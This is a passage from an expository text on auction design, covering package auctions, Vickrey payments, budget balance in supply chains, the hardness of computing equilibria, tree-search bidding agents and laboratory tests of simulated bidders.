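where the sum runs over the buyers in S. When bidding ends, the losers are holding out for nothing, so each π(i) is the surplus that buyer i actually receives. The seller and the buyers in S therefore already have at least as much as they could create on their own. (The argument ignores differences of an increment.) Ausubel and Milgrom also prove that no other core outcome gives the seller less revenue.

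The same inequality limits the surplus a buyer can get by departing from the rule. If the others bid straightforwardly, they and the seller end up with at least the value they could create without this buyer. The buyer's surplus is therefore at most the amount its presence adds to the total value, which is also its surplus under the Vickrey payment. In the opening example, the items are worth 19 with bidder 1 present and 8 without it, so bidder 1's surplus cannot exceed 11.

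When all buyers regard the items as substitutes in the strict sense, straightforward bidding gives every buyer this maximum simultaneously, so it is an ex post equilibrium. In Lavi and Oren's market for two substitutes, for example, the buyers pay 9 and 2, their Vickrey payments, instead of the 9 and 3 they paid in separate auctions.

### Complements, and waiting for someone else to pay

The equilibrium can break down if even one buyer regards the items as complements. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) gives the following market as an example.

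| | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Buyer 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Buyer 3 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The best allocation gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a total value of 70. Buyer 3 will bid up to 40 for the pair, so buyers 1 and 2 must together pay at least 40. If all three bid straightforwardly in small steps, buyers 1 and 2 raise their offers together and pay about 20 each, which leaves buyer 1 with a surplus of 10.

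Suppose buyer 1 tells its proxy that A is worth only 2. The proxy stops at 2, buyer 2's proxy keeps bidding to about 38, and the same two buyers win. Buyer 1's surplus rises to 28 at buyer 2's expense, which economists call free-riding. Requiring everyone to use a proxy does not prevent this, because the proxy bids straightforwardly on whatever values its owner reports.

Free-riding can also make the allocation less efficient. If B were worth only 35 to buyer 2, the two offers could total at most 37. Buyer 3 would win the pair, the total value would be 40 instead of 65, and buyer 1 would lose the surplus of 10 it could have had by bidding honestly.

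An agent that places its own bids can free-ride without guessing anyone's value. Ausubel and Milgrom show that against straightforward bidders, an agent's best strategy is to bid the usual amounts but place a new bid only when the auction would otherwise end. In this market, buyer 1 would wait while buyers 2 and 3 bid each other up, and then take A for almost nothing. An activity rule would make this strategy harder to use.

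This auction therefore fixes the exposure problem for complements, but guarantees that the simple rule is in the agent's interest only for substitutes. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the possible valuations include all those that meet the substitutes condition and at least one that does not, then some buyer in some market gains by departing from the rule.

### Adjusting payments after the bidding

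Buyer 1 gains by holding back because its bids affect what it pays. Parkes and Ungar remove this effect by calculating discounts after the bidding ends. They start from iBundle, an auction they introduced in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*. In iBundle, agents bid on every package that gives them the highest surplus at current prices. The auctioneer provisionally accepts the bids that bring in the most revenue and raises the prices of the packages that unsuccessful agents bid on.

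Their extended auction has three stages.

1. Run iBundle until every agent still bidding wins something. The provisional winners at this point will receive their packages.
2. Keep the auction open. Set aside one winner's bids at a time and let the other agents continue, until prices would also balance supply and demand without that winner.
3. Give each winner a discount equal to the revenue at final prices minus the highest revenue available without that winner.

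In the market above, suppose stage 1 ends with both winners facing prices of 20. Buyer 3 would pay 40 for the pair, so the auctioneer could collect the same 40 without buyer 1, and buyer 1's discount would be zero if calculated now. But when the auctioneer sets buyer 1's bids aside, buyers 2 and 3 compete further, and the price of B rises to 40 for buyer 2. Revenue at final prices is then 20 + 40 = 60, but the auctioneer could collect only 40 without buyer 1, so buyer 1 gets a discount of 20 and pays nothing. Without buyer 2, the auctioneer could sell A to buyer 1 for 20 and B to buyer 3 for 20, so buyer 2 also gets a discount of 20 and pays 20. With an increment of 5, the whole process takes 19 rounds, and the last four only determine the discounts.

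After the discount, a winner pays the Vickrey payment, which is what the others would have paid if the winner had been absent, minus what they pay now, so its own final price cancels out. Parkes and Ungar prove that straightforward bidding is then an ex post equilibrium for complements as well as substitutes, up to errors that vanish as the bid increment shrinks. If everyone must use a proxy, reporting true values becomes a dominant strategy, because bidders can't make threats or respond in other strange ways through a proxy.

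Stage 2 matters in practice. Parkes and Ungar tested iBundle in 2000, before they had added this stage. The final prices were close to the Vickrey payments in about 38% of problems, where "close" means that the errors added up to less than 2% of the allocation's value. Discounts alone raised that share to nearly 57%.

The seller may dislike the result, and buyer 3 has good reason to complain, because in the example the seller receives 20 although buyer 3 offered 40 for the same two items. Vickrey payments also allow losing buyers to collude. Suppose two buyers each value one of two identical items at 5, and a third values the pair at 20. If the first two each claim a value of 100, they win an item each and pay nothing. In Ausubel and Milgrom's auction, where winners pay their own bids, they would have to pay at least 20 in total for items worth 10 to them.

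The auctioneer must also hide some information from the agents. A winner's bids in stage 2 cannot benefit the winner itself, but they affect other winners' discounts, so colluding agents could use that stage to help each other. Parkes and Ungar suggest showing each agent only its own prices and provisional package, so that it cannot tell which stage the auction has reached. This secrecy would make the auction hard for outsiders to check.

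Blumrosen and Nisan show in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* that an ascending package auction can guarantee the best allocation for all valuations only if it uses package prices that are not just sums of item prices and that differ between bidders.

### Markets with sellers as well as buyers

Vickrey payments cause a worse problem when sellers also have private information. Suppose a buyer values an item at $10 and the seller's cost is $4. The buyer should pay only $4, the smallest amount that would have secured the trade, so that honesty is its best policy. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive $10. The auctioneer has to cover the $6 difference. It could charge entry fees, but agents that are unlikely to trade would then stay away.

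In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other payment rule solves this problem in general. If nobody knows in advance whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, a market cannot make every worthwhile trade while also covering its own payments, keeping participation voluntary and making honesty optimal. Babaioff and Walsh (2004) point out in *Incentive-Compatible, Budget-Balanced, yet Highly Efficient Auctions for Supply Chain Formation* that the theorem applies even if honesty only has to be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

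One buyer and one seller can still sometimes trade under these conditions, although Babaioff and Walsh say that they cannot trade at all. The auctioneer could announce a price of $7 and let each accept or refuse. Trade is then voluntary, needs no subsidy and gives neither side a reason to lie. If the buyer's value is $10 and the seller's cost is $4, both accept. If the buyer's value is $6, the buyer refuses, even though a price between $4 and $6 would benefit both.

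Supply chains have the same difficulty at every stage. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (Babaioff and Nisan, 2004) gives an example with three lemon pickers, three squeezers and three customers. Each picker can supply one lemon, each squeezer can turn one lemon into a glass of lemonade, and each customer wants one glass.

| | First glass | Second glass | Third glass |
|---|---|---|---|
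| Picking the lemon | $3 | $6 | $7 |
| Squeezing it | $1 | $3 | $6 |
| Total cost | $4 | $9 | $13 |
| Value to the customer | $12 | $11 | $7 |

The first two glasses are worth making, for a total gain of $10. With Vickrey payments, each of the two pickers receives $7, each squeezer receives $5 and each customer pays $9, so the market loses $3 on each glass.

Babaioff and Nisan avoid the loss by cancelling the least valuable trade, the second glass, and using the cancelled agents' bids as prices. The first picker receives $6, the first squeezer receives $3, and the first customer pays $11, so the market keeps $2. The total gain falls from $10 to $8. Nobody benefits from lying, because no winner's own bid sets its price. The second picker could win by asking for less than $3, but it would receive only $3 for a lemon that costs it $6.

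Babaioff and Walsh extend the method to networks in which producers need several inputs. For every type of customer that buys anything in the best allocation, the auction cancels one sale and the production behind it. A remaining buyer pays the highest cancelled bid from its own group or its Vickrey payment, whichever is larger, and a similar rule protects the budget on the sellers' side. If T is the number of sales to a type of customer in the best allocation, the auction keeps at least

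(T − 1) / T

of the highest possible value, taking the customer type with the smallest T. With 20 sales to each type, the guarantee is 95%. In a larger lemonade network with two sales to each of two types, it is 50%, and the actual value falls from $7.90 to $4.70, or 59%.

With only one sale, the guarantee is zero. Dave is the only customer in the cake market described earlier, so the auction would cancel his purchase and nobody would trade. That loss outweighs the benefit of giving agents a reason to bid honestly. Walsh and Wellman's myopic agents found the best allocation in this market, provided that they bid honestly.

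The guarantee also requires that there be only one way to make each good. The greedy-bad network fails this because two producers make good 5 from different inputs, and the auction may lose money on such networks. The auctioneer must also know which inputs each producer needs. Otherwise an agent may gain by asking for more than it needs, and preventing this takes further rules.

### Why designers still choose separate auctions

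A combined market needs someone to run it. Independent sellers, like those on Bansal and Garg's shopping websites, may not want to hand over their goods to one auctioneer, and the firms in a supply chain may be even less willing to disclose all their costs to one. Babaioff and Nisan show that a simple chain of markets can work without a central auctioneer. The lemon market passes its list of costs to the squeezing market, which adds its own and passes the totals to the lemonade market. The lemonade market passes information about customers' values back along the chain. Each market can then work out how many trades to make, but all of them have to follow the same protocol.

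The auctioneer's calculation is also harder. When each item is auctioned separately, the auctioneer only has to find the highest bid. Choosing the best combination of package bids, or the best allocation in a branching supply chain, is NP-hard in general, and Parkes and Ungar's auction has to solve such a problem in every round. Good software can handle many realistic cases, and Babaioff and Walsh give a fast method for networks with only a few types of customer. Even so, the 200 licences sold in Auction 113 can be combined in about 10⁶⁰ ways, and no bidder could value more than a tiny fraction of these packages.

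Package auctions can also be slower and bring in less money. Ausubel and Milgrom discuss an experiment that the FCC commissioned from the firm Cybernomics, which compared package auctions with separate auctions using the same randomly drawn values. The package auction took about three times as many rounds, and the separate auctions raised more revenue at every level of complementarity. But the package auction allocated the items better, and its advantage grew as the complementarities became stronger. The participants had short rounds and no expert advisers, so they may have bid more straightforwardly than companies in a real spectrum auction would.

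Separate auctions also give each item one price that everyone can see. With Vickrey payments, two buyers who made identical offers for a single item can pay very different amounts. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two buyers each offer 12 for either of two identical items, but the first offers 13 for the pair and the second offers 20. Each wins one item and pays the extra amount the other offered for a second item, so the first buyer pays 8 and the second pays 1. Such differences are sometimes illegal, and a public seller may find them hard to defend.

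When the items are substitutes, a designer who cares more about total value than revenue may gain little from changing the auction, since demand reduction did little harm to the allocation in simulations by Wellman and colleagues. For complements, the FCC tried a smaller change in 1994, when it began to let bidders withdraw some of their bids. Experiments suggest that this reduces the exposure problem but doesn't eliminate it.

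Package bidding makes most sense when one seller controls all the items, bidders need particular combinations, and only a few combinations are worth valuing. Under those conditions, Ausubel and Milgrom's version is the safer starting point for a seller who cares about revenue, while Parkes and Ungar's is safer for an organisation that mainly wants honest bids and can accept low payments.

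## Deciding whether to compute a strategic equilibrium

A designer who keeps a separate auction for each item has no rule that makes simple bidding safe. It would help to know the strategic equilibrium, in which every bidder bids as well as it can against the others. For most multi-item auctions, nobody can compute this equilibrium in full, but the obstacle and how much a designer can still learn both vary by market.

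### The case for equilibrium analysis

In the earlier sealed-bid auction, the winner pays its own bid and two bidders have values between $0 and $100. A seller who assumes that both bid their full values will expect about $67 on average. But a bidder who wins that way pays exactly what the item is worth to it and gains nothing, so every bidder has a reason to bid less. In the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bids half its value and the seller receives about $33 on average. By computing the equilibrium before the first sale, the seller can see that the $67 forecast is too high and replace it with one based on bids that no bidder has a reason to change.

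Equilibrium analysis can also support guarantees about efficiency. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) reviews several for sealed-bid auctions that run at the same time, one per item. If no set of items is worth more than the sum of its parts, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible total value when winners pay their own bids. When winners pay the second-highest bid, the guarantee is a quarter, provided that bidders do not bid above their values. The guarantees for straightforward bidding are much tighter, but they no longer hold once one bidder finds a more profitable way to bid. The equilibrium guarantees apply to bidders who have already looked for better strategies. Nobody has to compute an equilibrium to use these guarantees, but they do assume that the bidders reach one.

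### What the analysis needs

Economists call an agent's private information its type. In an auction for several items, a type consists of a value for every set of items and perhaps a budget. Equilibrium analysis starts from a probability distribution over the bidders' types.

In the market with two items, whether agent 2 should bid depends on this distribution. Agent 2 needs both items, which are worth 30 to it as a pair, and agent 1 wants either one. Suppose agent 1 bids straightforwardly and values an item at 12 with 60% probability and at 20 with 40% probability. If agent 2 also bids straightforwardly, it gains 7 when agent 1's value is 12 and loses 15 when it is 20, for an average loss of 1.80. If agent 2 instead treats the items it holds as already paid for, it gains 7 or loses 9, for an average gain of 0.60. Agent 2 should therefore enter only if it will keep bidding after the pair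 has stopped being profitable. If the two values are equally likely, both strategies lose money on average and agent 2 should stay out.

An equilibrium analysis must also account for how agent 1 would respond. A weaker agent 1 might bid 13 in the hope that agent 2 will take it for the stronger type and give up. Agent 2 would then have to allow for bluffing whenever it saw a bid of 13. Agent 1's plan depends on what agent 2 will infer from a bid, and that inference depends on agent 1's plan, so the analyst has to solve for both together. The analyst also has to decide what agents believe after a bid that has probability zero in equilibrium, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs in that case.

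Finally, each agent's strategy has to be at least as good as every other strategy it could use. Suppose two agents bid for two items in steps of 1 and prices cannot go above 3. Each item is in one of seven states, since either it has no bid or one of the two agents holds it at 1, 2 or 3. Two items therefore have 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of states. An agent can bid on an item in three of the seven states, when the item has no bid or the rival holds it at 1 or 2. Even a memoryless strategy involves 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2⁴², or about 4 trillion, such strategies. The table shows how quickly this number grows.

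| Items | Highest price | Possible valuations per agent | Situations an agent can face | Yes-or-no choices | Memoryless strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 49 | 42 | 4 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 490 | 420 | about 10¹²⁶ |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 343 | 441 | about 10¹³³ |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 92,610 | 132,300 | about 10³⁹'⁸²⁶ |

For n bidders, m items and R rounds, Pacaud and colleagues count

n(Rn + 1)^m

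situations, if budgets are unlimited and everyone knows everyone's values. Italy's 5G auction of 2018 had five bidders, twelve licences and 171 rounds. That gives more than 10³⁵ situations and at least 10²⁴⁷⁰ ways for the bidding to unfold. Uncertainty about types adds to both numbers. If each of the five bidders could be any of 100 types, there would be 100 times as many situations and 10 billion times as many ways for the auction to go.

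An auction can have an enormous number of strategies and still be solvable. In an ascending auction for one item, for example, honest bidding is an equilibrium up to a bid increment. People who call equilibrium analysis "intractable" may mean that nobody has found a formula for the equilibrium, that computing one is provably hard, or that nobody can write down the game.

### Auctions without a known formula

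Nobody has a general formula for equilibrium bidding in simultaneous ascending auctions, but some special cases have solutions. *An equilibrium analysis of the simultaneous ascending auction* (Goeree and Lien, 2014) gives the best known, for a clock auction with local bidders, who want one licence, and global bidders, who want several and value them more together than separately. For identical licences, it derives the price at which each global bidder should drop out. Pacaud and colleagues explain that a bidder's expected surplus varies smoothly in this format, so standard optimisation methods can find the best price. When the complementarities are regional, the solution covers only two global bidders.

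A small example shows how such a solution works. A global bidder values two licences at 110 together and at nothing separately. Each licence also has one local bidder, whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Both prices rise together, and a local bidder stays until the price reaches its value. When the first local bidder quits, at a price p, the global bidder is committed to that licence. The other licence is now worth 110 to it, so it will stay until the second local bidder quits, which happens on average at (p + 100)/2. Its expected surplus at the moment the first local bidder quits is

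110 − p − (p + 100)/2 = 60 − 1.5p.

This is negative once p exceeds 40. The global bidder should therefore quit if both local bidders are still bidding when each price reaches 40, although the pair would cost only 80 at that point. This plan earns it 20.8 on average. A straightforward bidder would stay until each price reached 55, or 110 in total, and would earn 14.1 on average. Where an equilibrium is available, using it can earn the bidder considerably more.

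The example is easy because a single number, the price at which to quit, describes the global bidder's whole plan until it wins a licence. If the bidder could settle for one licence, or if another global bidder wanted a different combination, it would need a much more complicated plan.

The other solved cases are just as narrow. The 2024 study by Pacaud and colleagues lists several, including one with two items, one global bidder, and pauses during which bidders can raise prices by more than the minimum. Another covers identical items whose values everyone knows, where the only equilibrium that survives repeated elimination of clearly inferior strategies is for bidders to reduce demand in the first round. Researchers may solve more cases, since not having found a formula so far does not prove that none exists.

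### Equilibria that are provably hard to find

For some auctions, there is evidence that no fast general method can find an equilibrium. Cai and Papadimitriou studied simultaneous sealed-bid auctions in which the winner of each item pays the second-highest bid for it. They proved that finding an exact Bayes-Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether most settings of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfy a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for every formula, and checking each setting is slow because even 30 variables have over a billion settings.

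The proof turns the formula into an auction with one item per variable and one extra item. Each variable's item has a rival who values it at about 1 or about 3, with equal probability. One special bidder does best by winning exactly those items whose rivals have low values, so the set it wins corresponds to a random setting of the variables. The extra item is worth slightly less to this bidder when that setting satisfies the formula. To know whether the extra item is worth its price, the bidder has to know whether more than half of all settings satisfy the formula. All the other bidders have simple additive values and bid almost honestly. The only hard part is finding the special bidder's best reply, and checking whether a proposed reply is best is just as hard.

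This theorem has limited practical importance. With 30 variables, a wrong choice about the extra item costs the bidder less than 0.0003, in an auction where prices are between 1 and 3. The theorem also concerns a sealed-bid auction. In an ascending auction, the bidder could see which prices rose above 1 and would then have only one setting to check.

Cai and Papadimitriou also proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard, but only for some margin of error between about one part in 1.3 million and one part in 1,400. An owner would usually accept a larger error, and the theorem leaves open whether an equilibrium accurate to 1% is easy to find. In the proof, each item covers a group of tasks and costs about 1, and one bidder wants the smallest collection of items that covers every task. A straightforward bidder with the same valuation would face the same problem whenever it looked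 for its best set, so this kind of hardness is no reason to prefer the simple rule.

Researchers have since found similar obstacles with a single item. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (*Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, 2025) studied sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays its own bid and one bidder's value may reveal something about another's. When values and bids come from a fixed list, deciding whether there is an equilibrium without randomised bids is NP-hard. An equilibrium with randomised bids always exists here, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, 2026) proved that finding even an approximate one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows a fast method. This holds even if the only permitted bids are 0,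 1/5 and 2/5.

Equilibria can be easier to compute in simpler settings. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first fast algorithms for one item when all bidders draw their values independently from the same continuous distribution. According to Chen and colleagues, it is still unknown whether fast algorithms exist when the distributions differ. In an ascending auction for one item, honest bidding works well without any computation, so the auction's format can matter as much as the number of items.

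### Markets nobody has written down as a game

An analyst looking for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium must first specify what each agent knows whenever it acts. Walsh and Wellman judged that, for their supply chains, even this first step was well beyond the game theory of 2003.

The difficulty is that messages can take any length of time to arrive. In the cake market, Carol might learn that she is winning the flour before or after she learns that Dave has raised his offer, and the order may affect her next bid. Ten messages in transit can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. The analyst would need a probability for each order and every agent's beliefs about what the others have already heard.

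Bidding in rounds removes this obstacle because every agent sees the new prices at the same time. Pacaud and colleagues write down the simultaneous ascending auction as a complete game, with a finite list of types for each bidder, though nobody can solve it at realistic sizes. An operator could make a supply chain easier to analyse by collecting bids in rounds, but would have to wait for the slowest message in each round.

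A single sealed-bid auction for the whole supply chain avoids the timing problem, but the analysis is still hard. Walsh and other researchers tried such an auction, with bids on packages of inputs and outputs. Babaioff and Walsh report that they could derive Bayes-Nash equilibria only for restricted types of network.

### What numerical solvers can do

A solver can often find an equilibrium when no formula exists. One common method starts with any strategy, computes the best reply to it, then the best reply to that, and so on. In the sealed-bid auction at the start of this section, the best reply to a bidder who bids their full value is to bid half one's own value. The best reply to that is also to bid half, so the process finds the equilibrium after one step. In harder auctions it may cycle through the same strategies without settling, so the result needs checking.

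*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (2023) applies this method to items sold one after another. The solver works backwards from the last sale in a simplified auction, where bidders react only to what everyone can infer from earlier rounds and make the same bid for all values within a range. A separate procedure then calculates an upper limit on what a bidder could gain by switching to any strategy in the original auction, including those the simplification excludes. The solver reproduced several known solutions and handled one auction in which an item's value depended on what else the bidder won.

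This check is the most useful part for a designer because it shows how much a bidder could still gain, not just that the program stopped. But a sequential auction has one round for each sale, while a simultaneous ascending auction may have hundreds of rounds, with bids on many items in each.

Other solvers let simulated bidders learn by playing against each other. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) points out that hardness theorems do not settle whether such learning will reach an approximate equilibrium in a given auction, because they concern the worst case and a particular market may be much easier. But the paper also describes most multi-stage auctions as having neither a theoretical solution nor a numerical method that can approximate one.

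Solvers that use a finite list of values and bids may also find an equilibrium that the original auction lacks. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), some auctions have an equilibrium when bidders must choose from a list but none when bids can be any number. Real ascending auctions have bid increments, so using the actual increment in the solver is the natural remedy. A much coarser list saves computing time but may model a different auction from the one being run.

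### Bidders that search ahead

An agent can bid strategically without computing an equilibrium. Pacaud and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which chess and Go programs also use. Before each bid, their agent simulates many possible continuations of the auction and chooses the bid with the best average result.

1. Starting from the current prices, follow bids that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried. All bidders choose simultaneously.
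2. On reaching a new situation, list up to 20 possible bids for each bidder. The list always includes not bidding, and the rest are the most profitable bids according to a price forecast.
3. Play out the rest of the auction, with every bidder using the single-price forecasting rule and a slightly different forecast.
4. Credit the results to the bids that led there, counting any loss eight times over.

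The simple rule has not disappeared. In step 3 it stands in for everything that happens beyond the few rounds the search can explore.

The forecast is a running average of results from repeated simulations, so each new result adjusts the old forecast instead of replacing it. Averaging helps when forecasts would otherwise swing back and forth, as in the earlier example of an agent that needs a pair. In a similar market, where the pair is worth 20 and the rival values either item at 12, the average settles at 10 for each item, just high enough to keep the agent out of the bidding. The average settled in every case Pacaud and colleagues tried, but they have not proved that it always will.

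In a simple test, an agent and its rival each value two items at 10 apiece, and the rival stops bidding whenever it holds one item. If the rival's budget is 3, the agent does best to buy both items for 3 each, for a surplus of 14. If the budget is 8, buying both yields a surplus of only 4, while letting the rival have one yields about 10. The tree-search agent switched between these plans at the right budget, whereas straightforward bidding and both forecasting rules in the test always tried to buy both items.

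The larger experiments covered 1,000 auctions of each size.

| Bidders | Items | What agents know about rivals | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | exact values and budgets | 50 seconds | average surplus 13 times as high when both search as when both bid straightforwardly |
| 3 | 9 | exact values and budgets | 100 seconds | bidders profit if all search, lose money if all bid straightforwardly |
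| 4 | 11 | exact values and budgets | 150 seconds | bidders profit if all search, lose money if all bid straightforwardly |
| 3 | 9 | probability distributions | 100 to 450 seconds | switching from straightforward bidding to search always pays |

Comparisons in which every agent uses the same rule exaggerate the search's advantage, because straightforward bidders greatly reduce each other's earnings in these auctions. A more informative test put one agent against three rivals that used an earlier tree search and two kinds of price forecast. The new search earned 63% more than a straightforward bidder in the same position. It won 26% of the items, compared with 42% for the straightforward bidder, but paid 53% less for each. It earned only 9% more than a bidder using the self-confirming distribution forecast and only 4% more than the earlier tree search, so a much simpler program could provide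 most of the gain over straightforward bidding.

In the 2024 study, Pacaud and colleagues removed the assumption that agents know their rivals' values. The simplest of their three methods assumes that each rival has average values and an average budget. Another runs nine searches, one for each combination of two rivals who may be weak, average or strong, and combines the results by vote. The third runs one search but draws a new combination of rivals for each simulation. Switching methods never raised an agent's surplus by more than 6%, so the simplest one is a reasonable starting point. Better information mattered more than the choice of method, and an agent that could see its rivals' true values always gained an advantage. The less the agents knew, the higher the prices they paid and the more often they made losses.

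Both studies found that it was an equilibrium for every bidder to use the search when bidders could choose only from a short list of rules, as in the empirical games described earlier. Neither found an equilibrium of the full auction, where bidders could use any strategy. The researchers also tuned the search on the kind of auction they tested. When they increased the weight on losses from eight to thirteen, switching from straightforward bidding to the search gained bidders almost nothing in one comparison. A designer would have to repeat the tuning for another market.

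### Does intractability justify a simple rule?

Walsh and Wellman assumed a simple rule because they could not solve for an equilibrium. That is a sound reason to choose a model, but not a reason to expect the other firms in a real market to follow the same rule.

Intractability counts against equilibrium as a prediction, because if an analyst with plenty of time cannot find the equilibrium, bidders probably can't either. Cai and Papadimitriou draw this conclusion from their theorems. They also consider whether bidders could reach equilibrium through practice. Bidders who keep the same values across auctions can learn enough about each other for some of the efficiency guarantees to apply, but if they draw new values each time, even a weaker form of equilibrium is NP-hard to reach.

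But bidders who cannot find an equilibrium may still depart from straightforward bidding. They need only one plan that beats the simple rule to profit from doing so, and such plans can be easy to find. A bidder who wants two identical items can see that asking for only one may keep the price down, and a few minutes of tree search will find other plans. Bidders have a strong incentive to look when the stakes are high. Deutsche Telekom spent €2.17 billion in Germany's 5G auction, and large mobile operators put considerable effort into estimating what their competitors will pay.

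Walsh and Wellman's other argument, that each agent has little influence when there are many of them, is a better defence of the simple rule because it concerns the bidders' incentives. They acknowledge that it is weaker in small networks, but equilibrium analysis is most likely to succeed there, so the two approaches tend to suit different markets. Medium-sized markets, with perhaps four bidders and a dozen items, are difficult because they are too large to solve but each bidder can still move prices. For these, a designer should simulate the rule against rivals that search for profitable departures from it, and should not assume that rivals will be harmless just because no equilibrium can be computed.

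### When an equilibrium is a poor guide

An auction can have several equilibria with different outcomes. Suppose two bidders each value each of two items at 10, and both know it. In one equilibrium, they compete until both prices reach about 10, and the seller receives about 20. In another, they take one item each, backed by a threat like the one in the collusive plan described earlier, and the seller receives about 2. An analyst who reported only one of these equilibria would give the seller a precise but possibly useless revenue forecast.

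Some equilibria are absurd. Suppose an item is worth 1 to one bidder and 10 to another in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, even though the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Theorists usually exclude such equilibria by assuming that nobody bids above its value, and some of the efficiency guarantees mentioned earlier depend on this assumption.

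A sensible plan can be risky if it relies on everyone else following it. In the simulations with four bidders, agents that shared the same forecast of competitive equilibrium prices divided up the items at low prices, for an average surplus of 10.8. This was not a strategic equilibrium, because an agent that switched to tree search earned 21.5. The others had given up most of their eligibility in the first round, so they could not respond when that agent took advantage of them.

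The analyst may also have the wrong distribution of values. The global bidder with a pair worth 110 should quit at 40 if the local bidders' values range from 0 to 100. If it believed they ranged only from 0 to 60, the same calculation would give a quitting price of about 53. The next table shows the global bidder's average surplus from each plan under four assumptions about the local bidders.

| Local bidders' actual values | Quit at 40 | Quit at 53 | Bid straightforwardly |
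|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from 0 to 100 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| Independent, from 0 to 60 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Independent, from 50 to 100 | 0 | −2.3 | −8.9 |
| Identical, from 0 to 100 | 28.0 | 30.2 | 30.3 |

When the two local bidders have identical values, they quit together and the global bidder never gets stuck with just one licence, so straightforward bidding earns it slightly more than quitting at 40. In this market, the possible cost of quitting at 40 is small and the protection against strong rivals is valuable. That tradeoff may be worse in other markets, so a designer who has computed an equilibrium strategy should produce a table like this one before using it, with straightforward bidding among the columns and some rivals who do not follow the equilibrium among the rows.

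## Using the rule to stand for bidders: people, spectrum auctions and language models

Researchers often simulate straightforward bidders to compare auction formats, because trial auctions with real bidders are rarely possible. In these simulations, the rule serves as a prediction of how other people or their software agents will bid. Its accuracy depends on who is bidding and on the question being studied, since reproducing the result of a past auction is easier than predicting which of two formats will work better.

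### People in the laboratory

In *Ascending prices and package bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2014) tested whether simulated straightforward bidders could predict when a package auction would allocate items well, and when it would do better than separate auctions. In the package auction, the price of each item rose while at least two bidders competed for it. A bidder could bid on any number of packages, each at the sum of its items' current prices, but could win only one. The separate auctions were run as a simultaneous ascending auction, with nearly the same screen and the same price steps.

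Each auction had three bidders and either four or six items. With six items, one "local" bidder valued only A, B and C, another valued only D, E and F, and a "global" bidder valued all six. Winners also paid a fixed shipping cost that covered several items, which made the items complements.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated the package auction 100 times for each of 300 random sets of values. In each round, each simulated bidder bid only on its most profitable package, or waited if it was already winning. They then chose some sets of values that the simulation predicted would lead to a perfect allocation and others that it predicted would lead to a poor one. They also noted whether the best allocation matched the bidders' roles, meaning that either the global bidder got everything or each local bidder got its own group of items. Students at Ohio State University then bid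 for real money in 358 package auctions and 245 simultaneous ascending auctions.

The table shows average efficiency, on a scale where a random allocation scores 0% and the best one 100%.

| Items | Does the best allocation match the roles? | Package auction, simulated | Package auction, people | Separate auctions, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | about 100% | 98.7% | 91.5% |
| 4 | yes | 82.1% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
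| 4 | no | about 100% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| 4 | no | 78.8% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| 6 | yes | about 100% | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| 6 | yes | 78.3% | 88.9% | 87.4% |
| 6 | no | about 100% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| 6 | no | 69.4% | 89.9% or just below | 89.9% |

In the last row the package auction averaged 89.6%, so the two formats were practically level. In the rows where the simulation predicted about 100%, people did well in the package auction, and better than in separate auctions, if the best allocation matched the roles. When it did not match, they fell far short of the prediction. With six items they scored ten points less than in separate auctions, so a designer who trusted the simulation would have picked the wrong format. The simulation also underestimated the results in several of the other cases. Whether the best allocation matched the roles predicted the better format more reliably than the simulation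 did.

The same researchers had reported a more favourable result in 2010, for items that were worth more together when geographically adjacent. In that experiment, the simulation often identified the conditions under which package bidding would do better. But the experiment included no cases where the simulation predicted a perfect allocation that cut across the roles, and the simulation later failed most clearly in those cases.

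Roles can affect which packages people bid on. Suppose a local bidder values A at 60, B at 50 and C at 30, and pays 20 for shipping. When each item costs 25, the profit is 45 on all three and 40 on A and B alone. When each costs 35, the profits are 15 and 20, so a straightforward bidder drops C. Many students in this position kept bidding for all three because those were "their" items. In the six-item auctions, local bidders bid on their second most profitable package 63% of the time when it matched their role and 38% of the time when it did not. A bid for all three items also brings in more money than a bid for A and B, 105 against 70 at these prices, so an auctioneer that maximises revenue tends to select it. This helps if the best allocation follows the roles and does harm otherwise.

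Kagel and colleagues made the simulation more accurate with a small change. They let each simulated bidder also bid on its second most profitable package 40% of the time, a figure they chose using the four-item auctions. The average gap between predicted and actual efficiency fell from 12.4 to 8.6 percentage points, and the revised simulation was also more accurate with six items. In one six-item case, the best allocation gave all six items to the global bidder. The original simulation often left three items unsold and predicted an average efficiency of 78%. The revised one predicted 97%, and the students achieved 99%.

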